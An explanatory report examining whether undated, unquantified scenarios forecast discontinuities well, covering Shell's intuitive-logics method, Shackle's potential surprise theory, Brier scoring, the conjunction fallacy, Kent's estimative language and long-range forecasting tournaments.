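# Do qualitative scenarios without numbers or dates forecast sudden change well?

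## What scenarios, forecasts and discontinuities are

Scenario planners prepare for the future by writing several accounts of how events could unfold. They usually do not mean these accounts, called scenarios, as predictions. A forecaster says what will happen, or how probable it is, ideally by a stated date. Advocates of scenarios say that stories capture sudden changes that models fitted to past data miss. Critics reply that a story without a date or a probability cannot be shown to be wrong, and so is not a forecast. People disagree in the same way about predictions of advanced AI, some of which are stories and some of which are probability curves.

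The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) trace its present use to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties. Kahn reportedly liked the word because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting. According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), the formal tool dates from the late 1950s, when RAND researchers described states of the world in which a weapons system or strategy would have to perform.

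Definitions have multiplied since. Spaniol and Rowland collected 405 statements of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept the 77 that defined the term, and counted the words. "Future" appeared 85 times, "description" 28, "possible" 26 and "plausible" 19. They used the most common words to build a composite definition, in which a scenario is a story or description set in the future, about forces mostly outside its users' control, plausible and free of contradiction, and one of a set of meaningfully different scenarios. Neither "probability" nor "date" is among the 26 most common words. Their absence is partly due to the method, since Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on one school of scenario writing and excluded phrases that only said what scenarios are not, such as "not forecasts".

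Scenarios also differ in how much of the path to a future they describe. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins distinguish end-state scenarios, which describe a future situation, from chain scenarios, which describe how it came about. The difference matters for sudden change because an end-state scenario can include a past collapse without explaining what triggered it or how fast it happened.

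### The intuitive-logics procedure

More than two dozen techniques exist, but the dominant one is intuitive logics. Pierre Wack developed it at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, and Peter Schwartz spread it through a popular book and a consultancy, the Global Business Network. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard method. It needs no equations. A group talks, sorts and writes, and can finish a short version in a day.

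*Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) sets out the process in eight stages. A city council could use it, for example, to decide whether to invest in an old industrial quarter.

1. The group agrees on a focal question and a timescale, here perhaps "Should we invest in the quarter over the next fifteen years?"
2. Members list the driving forces that could affect the answer, first alone and then together. Sample notes from Wright and colleagues include the stability of interest rates, demand for buy-to-rent property, the supply of cheap brownfield land and the degree of central government support for local initiatives.
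3. The group puts related forces into clusters and names them. The first three notes go together under "level of growth in inner city housing".
4. For each cluster the group defines two extreme outcomes that are still plausible within the timescale.
5. The group places the clusters on a chart of impact against predictability and picks the two that combine high impact with low predictability.
6. Those two become axes. If the council picks housing growth (high or low) and central government support (strong or weak), the axes cross to make four boxes.
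7. The group lists the broad features of the world in each box.
8. Sub-groups turn each list into a story, with key events, their order and the reasons for them.

In Schwartz's version, which FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* describes for workshop leaders, participants also look for signposts, which are early signs that the world is moving towards one of the stories. The council might watch planning applications and the next national budget. FoAM also has participants answer the focal question separately for each of the four worlds, to see whether the decision would change.

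The result depends a good deal on stage five, because a force that nobody wrote down, or that the group considered predictable, cannot distinguish the four worlds, however large its effects would be. FoAM, which uses and likes the method, says the stories tend to come out as caricatures of the present.

### Two other schools

In *The origins and evolution of scenario techniques in long range business planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sorted scenario techniques into three schools, and most later writers use the same division. One school, intuitive logics, goes back to Kahn's work at RAND.

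Probabilistic modified trends, a method that attaches probabilities to events, also began at RAND, with Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon. Bishop and colleagues point out that the name covers two quite different techniques. In trend-impact analysis, the analyst projects a trend from past data, then asks experts which events could change it, how probable each event is and how large its effect would be. If the trend alone takes demand for a product from 100 to 120 in ten years, and experts see a 30% chance of an event that would cut the final figure by 20, the average outcome is 120 − 0.3 × 20 = 114. Demand in this example would end at either 120 or 100, so a user interested in discontinuities needs the spread as well as the average. In cross-impact analysis, the experts estimate how one event would change the probability of the others.

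The French school, La Prospective, began with Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, and Michel Godet is its best-known later figure. Spaniol and Rowland distinguish the schools by the kind of future each focuses on, which is plausible for intuitive logics, preferred for La Prospective and probable for the modified-trends school. This is a fair first guide, but the schools overlap. Godet built computer tools for generating scenarios, including a form of cross-impact analysis, so a planner in the French tradition may well produce probabilities too.

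### What counts as a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a lasting, sharp departure from an earlier trend or structure. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a critique of environmental researchers' global scenarios, reserves the term for a significant shift in how a system is built and behaves, and excludes transient perturbations, after which the system returns to its previous course. For example, a country that fixes its currency's exchange rate to the dollar goes through a discontinuity if its central bank abandons the fixed rate for good and lets the currency float, but not if the rate slips for a week and the bank restores it.

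Telling the two apart can take years. According to *Global Discontinuity*, many scenario analysts decided after the "great recession" that short-lived events would have little effect on long-term patterns. But during a crisis, nobody knows yet whether it will be short-lived.

A discontinuity is not always a surprise, because surprise depends on who is looking and when. *Writing on the Wall* (van Notten, 2005) lists upheavals that few Europeans would have predicted 25 years earlier, including the collapse of communism, the wars in the former Yugoslavia and the single European currency. All of these were discontinuities. But the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set 1 January 1999 as the latest starting date for the currency, so by 1998 bankers expected a change that would have astonished them in 1980.

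A forecaster can make three different claims about a currency peg: that it could break, that it probably will, or that it will break by the end of 2028. A believable mechanism is enough to show that a break is possible. Showing that it is likely also requires weighing that mechanism against everything that might hold the peg in place. Predicting when it will happen requires knowing how fast the pressure builds or what would trigger the break. A forecaster can know one of these things without knowing the others. For example, a geologist can be nearly certain that a fault will rupture without knowing in which decade, and voters can know the date of a referendum without knowing how it will turn out.

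"Likely" also means very little without a time period. Suppose the peg has a 5% chance of breaking in any year in which it has not broken yet, a figure statisticians call the hazard rate. The chance that it breaks within $n$ years is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% over ten years, 64% over twenty and 92% over fifty. Two people who agree on the hazard rate can therefore disagree about whether the break is unlikely or almost certain because they are looking different distances ahead.

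### Numbers and dates are separate properties

A forecast can be a story with dates or a quantitative model without them, though people often talk as if every forecast were either a vague story or a dated model. The peg gives an example of each combination.

| | No date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Story in words** | Savers lose faith in the government and move their money abroad, and the central bank lets the currency float. | A disputed election in autumn 2027 starts a run on the banks, and the currency floats by spring 2028. |
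| **Result from a model** | Once reserves fall below a third of the country's short-term foreign debt, a run on the currency feeds itself. | Reserves of $60 billion are shrinking by $3 billion a month from January 2027, so they run out at the end of August 2028. |

*An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003), which draws on about 70 scenario studies, classifies scenarios by whether their data are qualitative or quantitative and, separately, by their time scale. Its example of a qualitative study, a set of scenarios by the Dutch telecom company KPN about the consumer in 2015, specifies a year but rests on values and behaviour that nobody could fully quantify.

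The first stage of intuitive logics sets a timescale, so the method is less timeless than its critics sometimes suggest. But a single horizon for the whole set of scenarios is a weak sort of date. If the council writes four incompatible stories about its quarter in fifteen years' time, it has said that each could be true by then, but not that any will be. In this report, a scenario counts as dated only if its own events are tied to stated years or months.

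The word "numbers" can also mean either quantities inside a scenario or a probability attached to it. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published emissions scenarios with many quantities, calculated by computer models out to 2100, but no probabilities. *Global Discontinuity* treats leaving out probabilities as part of good scenario practice. A scenario can just as easily have a probability without quantities. For example, an expert can read the story about the disputed election and give it a 10% chance without using a model.

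Readers can check the story about the election because it gives a date, even though it has no equations. By the summer of 2028, they will know whether the currency has floated. The model with the debt threshold is far more precise, but it gives no date, so thirty years could pass without anyone learning whether it was useful for timing.

### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast needs a resolvable question, one worded so that by a stated date anyone can say whether the event happened. For example, "Will the central bank announce by 31 December 2028 that it no longer defends the fixed rate?" is close enough to resolvable, but "Will the peg come under pressure?" has no date and doesn't define pressure.

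The usual score for the answer is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It measures the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened, added up over both outcomes:

$$B = (f - o)^2 + \big((1-f) - (1-o)\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the forecaster said 90%. If the event happens, the score is $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. If it does not, the score is $(0.9-0)^2 + (0.1-1)^2 = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62$. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the price of complete certainty in the wrong direction. Saying 50% earns 0.5 whatever happens. (Some writers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every figure, so it pays to check which version a study uses.)

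A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 90%, saying 90% gives an expected score of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. Rounding up to certainty gives 0.20, and hedging down to 70% gives 0.26.

One forecast shows very little about a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 70% on fifty separate questions, about 35 of those events should occur. Calibration alone is a low standard, though, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the particular case can often meet it by using the base rate, how often events of that kind have happened in the past.

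Suppose five of every hundred pegs break in a given year. A forecaster who gives every peg a 5% chance of breaking each year is perfectly calibrated but doesn't warn of any particular break. Her average Brier score is 0.095, only slightly better than the 0.10 scored by someone who says pegs never break. A forecaster with more insight gives ten pegs a 40% chance and the other ninety a 1% chance. If four of the ten and one of the ninety break, she scores about 0.068. That is clearly better than the base-rate forecast, but luck could easily hide the difference over a handful of cases, and there are seldom many sudden changes to score.

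One weakness of base rates is that they depend on what the forecaster counts as the same kind of event. A forecaster judging whether a currency peg will break could count all pegs, only those of indebted countries, or only those that survived the last crisis, and each choice gives a different figure. For something that has never happened, a plain count gives zero, which almost nobody thinks is the right forecast.

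## The case for scenarios without numbers or dates

Forecasters have no past cases to count when they face something unprecedented. People who favour scenarios without numbers or dates think many of the most important changes are unprecedented, and that planners should respond with better stories rather than better models. Three of their four arguments are about what anyone can know of the future, and the other is about what scenarios are for.

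### Equations carry the past forward

Wack (1985) argues in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Most forecasts assume that tomorrow will resemble today. This is true often enough for managers to trust them, but they fail when a major shift comes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

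*Global Discontinuity* attributes smooth projections to the way researchers build their models. Studies of the global environment rely heavily on integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate. The modeller writes equations that relate, say, income to energy use, sets the parameters so that the equations reproduce past data, and uses them to project decades ahead. The results are smooth because the inputs change gradually and the relationships between them stay fixed. But a crisis might change a society's institutions and values, and describing that society might then take different equations, which data from before the crisis would not supply.

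The paper's term for the resulting habit is continuity bias. It gives four causes, which come from its authors' experience and not from a count or an experiment:

- Many analysts assume that the world changes gradually, or hope that shocks will average out in the long run.
- Scientists are reluctant to speculate, and they expect extraordinary claims to come with extraordinary proof, which no story about the future can have.
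- Governments take part in many assessments, and cautious officials from different countries have to agree on the result. For the climate panel's emissions scenarios of 2000, this ruled out even imaginative titles.
- Researchers have few practical methods for handling sudden change mathematically, so they use the methods they have.

Only the last of these is specific to equations. The other three could affect people writing stories just as much, and apparently they did. The emissions scenarios of 2000 included narratives, but the panel explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. Critics complained that the storylines that followed in the 2010s all ran "like clockwork" to the end of the century. *Global Discontinuity* points out that modellers drafted most of those storylines. That may well explain the smoothness, but if modellers keep the bias when they put their equations aside,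 writing in words does not remove it.

*Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, a review of scenario planning and of methods for spotting early signs of change, describes another way stories end up tame. Writers choose driving forces that resemble their own recent experience, so the scenarios are easy to imagine and unsurprising. The paper also claims that writers can imagine causes that have left no trace in present data. They can, but the standard procedure doesn't require them to. The paper's remedy is to work backwards from an extreme outcome. A company could start with a collapse in its cash flow and ask what might have caused it, such as a strike or a product safety scare.

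Equations fitted to the past can produce a break. Suppose a fish stock of $x$ thousand tonnes grows each year by $0.4x(1 - x/100)$. Growth peaks at 10 thousand tonnes a year, when the stock is 50. If boats catch 6 thousand tonnes a year, the stock settles at about 82, and if they catch 8 it settles at about 72. A straight line through those two points gives a stock of about 58 for a catch of 11. But the stock can never replace 11 thousand tonnes a year, so it shrinks until no fish are left. A biologist could fit the growth equation to data from before the collapse and still predict the collapse, because the equation describes how fish reproduce. *Global Discontinuity* itself recommends two kinds of model that can behave like this: system dynamics, which represents feedbacks, and agent-based models, which simulate many separate actors.

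So the argument works against models that leave out the mechanism behind a sudden change. People may also stop looking for missing mechanisms once they own an expensive model, which Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) call "model lock-in" in *Living in the Futures*. Both had worked at Shell, which built a large world energy model for its 2007 scenarios. The financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima nuclear accident all followed within a few years, and none fitted the model. But Shell had also used the model to trace the effects of a deep recession, which helped its planners present credible recession scenarios to the executive committee within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse in 2008.

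### Probabilities need a complete list of outcomes

A forecaster who divides 100% among several outcomes assumes she has listed everything that could happen. The economist George Shackle thought nobody could do this for the most important decisions, and in the 1940s and 1950s he developed an alternative, Potential Surprise Theory. In *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire (2017) argues that Shackle's work supplies the theory scenario planners lack. Shackle himself wrote to Shell's chief economist of the "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios.

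Shackle began by separating decisions that people can repeat from decisions that they can't. If someone tosses a coin a thousand times, the share of heads is a good guide to the next thousand tosses. Drilling for oil is a little like this. Shell's managers could not know what a given well would find, but Wack notes that they could use geological theory and evidence from similar rock structures. But when a government chooses between land-based and submarine-based missiles, its rivals respond and nobody will face the same choice again. Shackle called such decisions crucial and held that frequencies don't help people make them.

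One reply is that probabilities can express a person's degree of belief and need not come from frequencies. Shackle objected that they must still add up to one. In the currency peg example, an analyst assigns probabilities to three outcomes, and then a colleague suggests a fourth, that the country could give up its currency and adopt the dollar.

| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise (0 to 10), before and after |
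|---|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps the rate | 70% | 65% | 0 |
| The bank moves to a lower fixed rate | 20% | 19% | 2 |
| The currency floats | 10% | 9% | 3 |
| The country adopts the dollar | not on the list | 7% | 5 (once listed) |

To make room for a new outcome, the analyst has had to cut her first three probabilities, although she has learned nothing that makes any of those outcomes harder to bring about. Shackle replaced probability with a scale of surprise that runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to complete astonishment. The analyst rates each outcome by how surprised she would be if it happened while she still saw the world as she does now. These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so she can add an outcome without changing the other ratings.

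To choose between strategies, a decision-maker picks out the gain and the loss from each that most hold her attention, given how large and how surprising they would be. Then she compares the pairs. Derbyshire sees a close match with intuitive logics, which also works from extreme but plausible outcomes. He adds that Shell's planners in the 1970s deliberately left out probabilities, because participants lost interest in any future with a low probability, even if it could do great damage.

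Shackle's objection is weaker than it looks, because the analyst could have started with a fourth line, "something else", at 10%. When her colleague mentions the dollar, she can take the 7% from that line and leave the other three figures unchanged. Shackle rejected this device because it merely admits that the list is incomplete. People also seem to make such catch-all categories too small. When asked how likely they are to be delayed tomorrow, they typically give a lower figure than the sum of their separate estimates for oversleeping, traffic and so on. But analysts can respond by making the category bigger, without giving up on probabilities.

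A resolvable question mostly avoids the problem of unimagined outcomes. "Will the central bank still defend the fixed rate on 31 December 2028?" can only be answered yes or no, and "no" covers every way out of the peg, including those nobody has thought of. The forecaster still has to guess how much the unimagined ways add to the probability of a "no". A country that abandons its peg changes its own circumstances for good, but an analyst can still count how often countries do it. Even a rough base rate is usually better than none, though Derbyshire, following Shackle, denies that pooling cases helps with crucial decisions.

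Ratings of surprise also omit how likely each outcome is, which decision makers need to know. The analyst might find it perfectly possible that the peg holds and perfectly possible that it breaks, and so rate the surprise of both at zero. A company treasurer deciding how much to pay for insurance against a break would learn nothing from these ratings, because the right price is very different if the chance of a break is 10% than if it is 50%.

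Shell's planners themselves used probability when they needed to rule something out. One of their 1972 scenarios avoided an oil crisis partly by assuming that companies would find enough new oil everywhere at once. According to Wack, Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for any one oil province but thought it very small for all of them together. For three independent provinces, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Because each find was plausible on its own, the planners had to consider the joint probability to see that the scenario was implausible.

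Readers tend to find a story more believable when it has more details, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true and so can make the story less likely. Derbyshire takes this as evidence that people decide by plausibility rather than probability. That may be right, but the effect is also a good reason to distrust plausibility as a guide to what will happen.

### The kind of break can be clear when the date is not

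Wack told planners to look for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Forecasters can date the flood because they know how fast the water travels. Often they lack that kind of information and can predict an event but not its date. A builder in the Philippines, for instance, knows that a typhoon will hit his roof, but not when.

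An analyst can foresee how a speculative bubble will end without knowing when. Suppose that flats in a city normally sell for twenty times their yearly rent. A flat that rents for $12,000 a year would then cost $240,000, but buyers are paying $400,000 because they expect to resell it for more. This works only while new buyers keep arriving with more money. When they stop, the owners who bought to resell have no reason to hold on, many sell at once, and the price falls back towards $240,000. The analyst can work out the direction, rough size and mechanism of the fall from today's prices and rents, but not the date, which depends on when buyers lose confidence that others will pay more. A rise in interest rates or a failed bank could trigger that loss of confidence, or it could happen with little or no trigger.

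Whether this is enough to act on depends on what waiting costs. The builder pays for a strong roof once, and it is useful whenever the typhoon comes, as long as the roof is still there. An investor who bets against the flats pays for every year that she waits. Say that her contract pays $160,000 when the price falls back to $240,000 and costs $20,000 a year to keep open. If the fall comes after three years, she makes $100,000. If it comes after twelve, she loses $80,000. With a constant hazard rate $h$, the average wait is $1/h$ years, so (leaving interest aside) the bet pays on average only if

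$$160{,}000 > \frac{20{,}000}{h}, \quad \text{that is, } h > 12.5\% \text{ a year.}$$

A planner doesn't need to know when an event will happen, but she does need some idea of how often it is likely to happen. Even the builder in Wack's example relies on this, since the example works only because typhoons are frequent in the Philippines.

By 1973, Wack's team at Shell thought that a disruption of the oil supply was inevitable but did not know how soon it would come. So the team wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off.

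A limit on waiting time also allows the analyst to find out that she was wrong. The flats may be expensive because rents are about to rise, in which case there is no bubble. Suppose that she starts out 80% sure of the bubble, and thinks that a real one has a 20% chance of bursting in any year. After ten years without a crash, her confidence should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8^{10}}{0.8 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.2} \approx 30\%.$$

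If she had said only that the bubble would burst eventually, the ten quiet years would have taught her nothing.

### Scenarios as preparation, not prediction

Many scenario planners would reply that all of this is irrelevant because they aren't trying to forecast. Wilkinson and Kupers quote a member of Shell's scenario team on how the planners responded when colleagues congratulated them on getting high oil prices right. "We're not forecasters," they answered. "We're your 'personal trainers.'"

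Wack explains that a manager chooses among the options that make sense within his mental model of the world. If that model has no place for an oil shortage, he won't prepare for one, even if he has a good forecast. Wack's team at first wanted to write scenarios it would not be ashamed of when it later compared them with events, but after 1972 it set out to change how managers saw the world. Wilkinson and Kupers argue that stories suit this purpose because managers can discuss an unwelcome future without having to argue for or against it. When Shell's planners wrote three scenarios, managers were tempted to treat the middle one as the best guess, so from 1989 the planners usually wrote two.

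This is an argument against reading scenarios as predictions, but it doesn't rule out using numbers. Wilkinson and Kupers call quantification essential, partly because a company full of engineers tends to dismiss people who can't put figures on their claims.

This is a reasonable aim for a planning method, but anyone who defends scenarios this way gives up the claim that they forecast sudden change well. Wilkinson and Kupers accept this, and have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies did, despite the legend about the 1970s. Other advocates defend scenarios this way but still claim forecasting successes. Derbyshire counts Shell's anticipation of the oil crises as a success for the method, and Wack writes of the coming disruption that "we knew it would happen". If such successes count in favour of scenarios, the sudden changes that scenario writers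 missed must count against them.

Accuracy also matters for preparation, because preparation takes money and attention. A scenario may change managers' minds and still leave their company worse off if it leads them to spend heavily on preparing for something very unlikely. Rehearsing a few futures can also narrow what people notice. *Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* reports the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's worry that managers will wait for the events in their scenarios and be slow to react to anything else.

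The evidence that scenarios change decisions is mixed. By Wack's account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres really acted on the 1972 scenarios. The management magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base real decisions on them. But Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies that found formal foresight work made them better at perceiving change and responding to it. Companies that pay for foresight may have been more alert to begin with, though, and a survey can't easily separate that from the effect of the foresight work. Schoemaker and Phadnis write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted but had a far deeper impact because senior leaders took more ownership of them. If that is right, scenarios can influence decisions more without anticipating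 change any better.

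## The case for dates and probabilities

People who want forecasters to give dates and probabilities complain that an undated scenario can never be shown to be wrong. Suppose a writer says that a country could abandon its currency peg. If the country does, the writer seems to have foreseen it. But even if the peg holds for twenty years, nobody counts the scenario as a mistake, because the peg could still break later.

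A bolder claim, that the peg will break one day, carries almost as little risk of being wrong. If the peg has a 3% chance of breaking each year, it has a 95% chance of breaking within a century.

Sets of scenarios are also hard to judge in hindsight. The city council that crossed housing growth with government support got four stories about its industrial quarter. Growth will turn out fairly high or fairly low, and support fairly strong or fairly weak, so one of the four will look roughly right whatever happens, and people will probably remember that one. One story would also have looked roughly right if the council had chosen its two axes at random.

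### Scoring one possible break, then ten

An analyst who gives the peg a 3% hazard rate can turn it into a forecast for the next ten years:

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

(Adding up ten lots of 3% gives 30%, which is close. Over fifty years, adding gives an impossible 150%, and the correct figure is 78%.)

Her Brier score depends on what the peg does:

- If it breaks, she scores $(0.26-1)^2 + (0.74-0)^2 \approx 1.10$.
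- If it holds, she scores $(0.26-0)^2 + (0.74-1)^2 \approx 0.14$.

Someone who gave a fair warning scored 1.10, which may seem harsh but is better than the 1.81 a colleague would have scored by saying 5%.

The sentence "a break could come" can't be scored because it gives no probability, and any probability above zero is consistent with it. A generous reader can therefore credit the writer with a nearly perfect score whatever happens. If a break comes, the reader can take her to have meant 90%, which scores 0.02. If ten quiet years pass, the reader can take her to have meant 5%, which scores 0.005.

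Suppose a writer publishes stories about ten countries, each with a currency peg that could break, and each peg independently has a 3% chance of breaking in any year it is still in place. Over ten years, he can expect about 2.6 of the pegs to break. The chance that at least one breaks is 95%, so he will almost certainly have a success to show. But he has only listed ten pegs, which takes no forecasting skill.

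If readers treated his stories as ten firm predictions, he would lose 14.8 points for the 7.4 false alarms. Someone who said that no peg would break would lose only 5.2, and someone who gave each peg a 26% chance of breaking would lose about 3.8. The writer can fairly answer that he never predicted anything, but then he can't count the 2.6 breaks as correct predictions.

### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

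Two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow this rule when they judge stories about the future (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). They asked half of a group of 245 students to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked the other half to estimate the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. Any flood that fits the second description also fits the first, but the average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the first and 3.1% for the second.

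The researchers then questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%. The forecasters also rated a 30% fall in American oil consumption as more likely when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36% against 0.22%).

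This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an outcome would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are to happen. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break in relations 60% of the time, the chance of both is 0.6%, but a reader who has just pictured the invasion has the 60% in mind.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the result can't be explained by people taking "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion, since each group saw only one version. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that biases of this sort largely depend on asking for probabilities instead of frequencies, and the fallacy does become much rarer when people are asked how many cases out of a hundred fit each description. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that judgements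 of frequency show large biases too. Scenario readers usually get a single story and aren't asked to count cases, so they have little protection from the fallacy whichever side is right.

But the people in these experiments gave numerical probabilities for dated events, so numbers and dates do not prevent the fallacy, though they do allow someone to notice it. Tversky and Kahneman could compare 0.47% with 0.14%, but they would have learned little if both groups had called their event "plausible".

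Dates can even make a scenario more misleading, because a date is one more detail. A story in which a disputed election in autumn 2027 brings down the peg by spring 2028 is less likely than the peg falling by then for any reason, but readers may well find it more convincing. A writer who dates her story should therefore say how probable she thinks it is.

People who judge a break by a single story can also underestimate its probability. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who rely on scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A bank run, a war, a failed harvest or a scandal could each end the peg. If there are twenty independent routes to a break, each with a 1% chance, the total chance is about 18%, but someone who has imagined only one route may put the chance at only 1%. They still think scenarios can stimulate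 the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

### What "serious possibility" means

A scenario writer could try to partly satisfy the critics by adding a phrase such as "a serious possibility". American intelligence analysts used that phrase in a March 1951 estimate, which Sherman Kent describes in *Words of Estimative Probability*. They gave a date but no number, writing that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility".

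A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

No attack came, so a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.08, Kent's 65% about 0.85, and a forecast of 80% 1.28. The sentence the board had approved was a good forecast or a bad one depending on which member's interpretation was scored.

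This was one phrase and one small group, and people agree more on what some other phrases mean. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey in which intelligence staff broadly agreed on "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed a lot about others. Such disagreements can do harm. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) recounts that American military chiefs privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took that to mean the odds were good.

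Kent wanted to give a few phrases fixed numerical meanings. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12. He started with eleven levels but cut them to five because he thought the evidence was too poor to support finer distinctions.

Kent also thought that an analyst who knows only that an important event is neither certain nor impossible should call it "possible", without giving odds, so that readers would make contingency plans. This is a good argument for some undated scenarios. But Kent added that the word may not have this effect if analysts have already given readers many possibilities of little consequence. So a writer who lists ten possible breaks can do harm even if nobody counts the false alarms, because readers may ignore the next warning.

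### How much precision is worth

Kent worried that finer distinctions would be spurious. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered subjects such as elections, economic growth in China and North Korean nuclear tests. All had clear closing dates, and the volunteers answered in percentages.

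The researchers scored the original forecasts, rounded them to imitate verbal categories, and scored them again. To imitate "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, they divided the scale into three and moved every forecast to the middle of its third. A forecast of 97% became 83.3%. If the event happened, the Brier score for that forecast rose from about 0.002 to about 0.056. They also rounded the forecasts to two categories to imitate phrases such as "we judge that", which show only which side of 50% the analyst's estimate is on.

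The table gives the median increase in Brier score, so larger numbers mean that rounding lost more accuracy.

| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most from rounding because their confident forecasts were usually right and rounding made those forecasts less confident. Their percentage losses look so large partly because their original scores were close to zero. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories, the number Kent had rejected as too fine.

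For most people, though, seven categories were nearly as good as percentages. The official American intelligence vocabulary also has seven levels, but they are narrower at the extremes, and using it worsened even superforecasters' scores by only 1.7% at the median. So words can work fairly well if everyone agrees on what numbers they stand for. A bare "could" does much worse because it covers almost the whole scale. A reader who took its midpoint, 50%, would score 0.5 every time, while the volunteers averaged about 0.31 with their own numbers.

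Forecasts of sudden change usually fall at the low end of the probability scale, where the results were more mixed. For forecasts of 14% or less, rounding to seven categories improved the median score of all forecasters by 0.5% but made the superforecasters' median score 32% worse. Distinguishing 3% from 10% apparently helps a few very good forecasters a lot and most people only a little.

The skill of using precise probabilities does not seem to be limited to mathematical people. After controlling for overall accuracy, Friedman and colleagues found that education, numeracy and thinking style hardly predicted who benefited from precision, but that practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability did.

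The study's main limitation as evidence about scenarios is that people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. It shows that vague probabilities waste information about the next few months, but it doesn't measure how much anyone knows about the next twenty years. The researchers also rounded the forecasts afterwards instead of assigning some volunteers to answer in words.

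### Forecasts scored after 25 years

A few forecasts cover much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in international affairs and other well-educated people for probability forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

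One set of questions was about whether particular countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006. The other set, asked only in 1997, was about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Nine of the 40 possible changes happened within 25 years.

Experts predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-experts did. For countries that joined the nuclear powers within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% and non-experts 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. Their 25-year scores, converted to the 0-to-2 Brier scale, were about 0.10 for experts and 0.16 for non-experts. Giving every country the true base rate would have scored 0.20, although nobody could have known that rate in advance.

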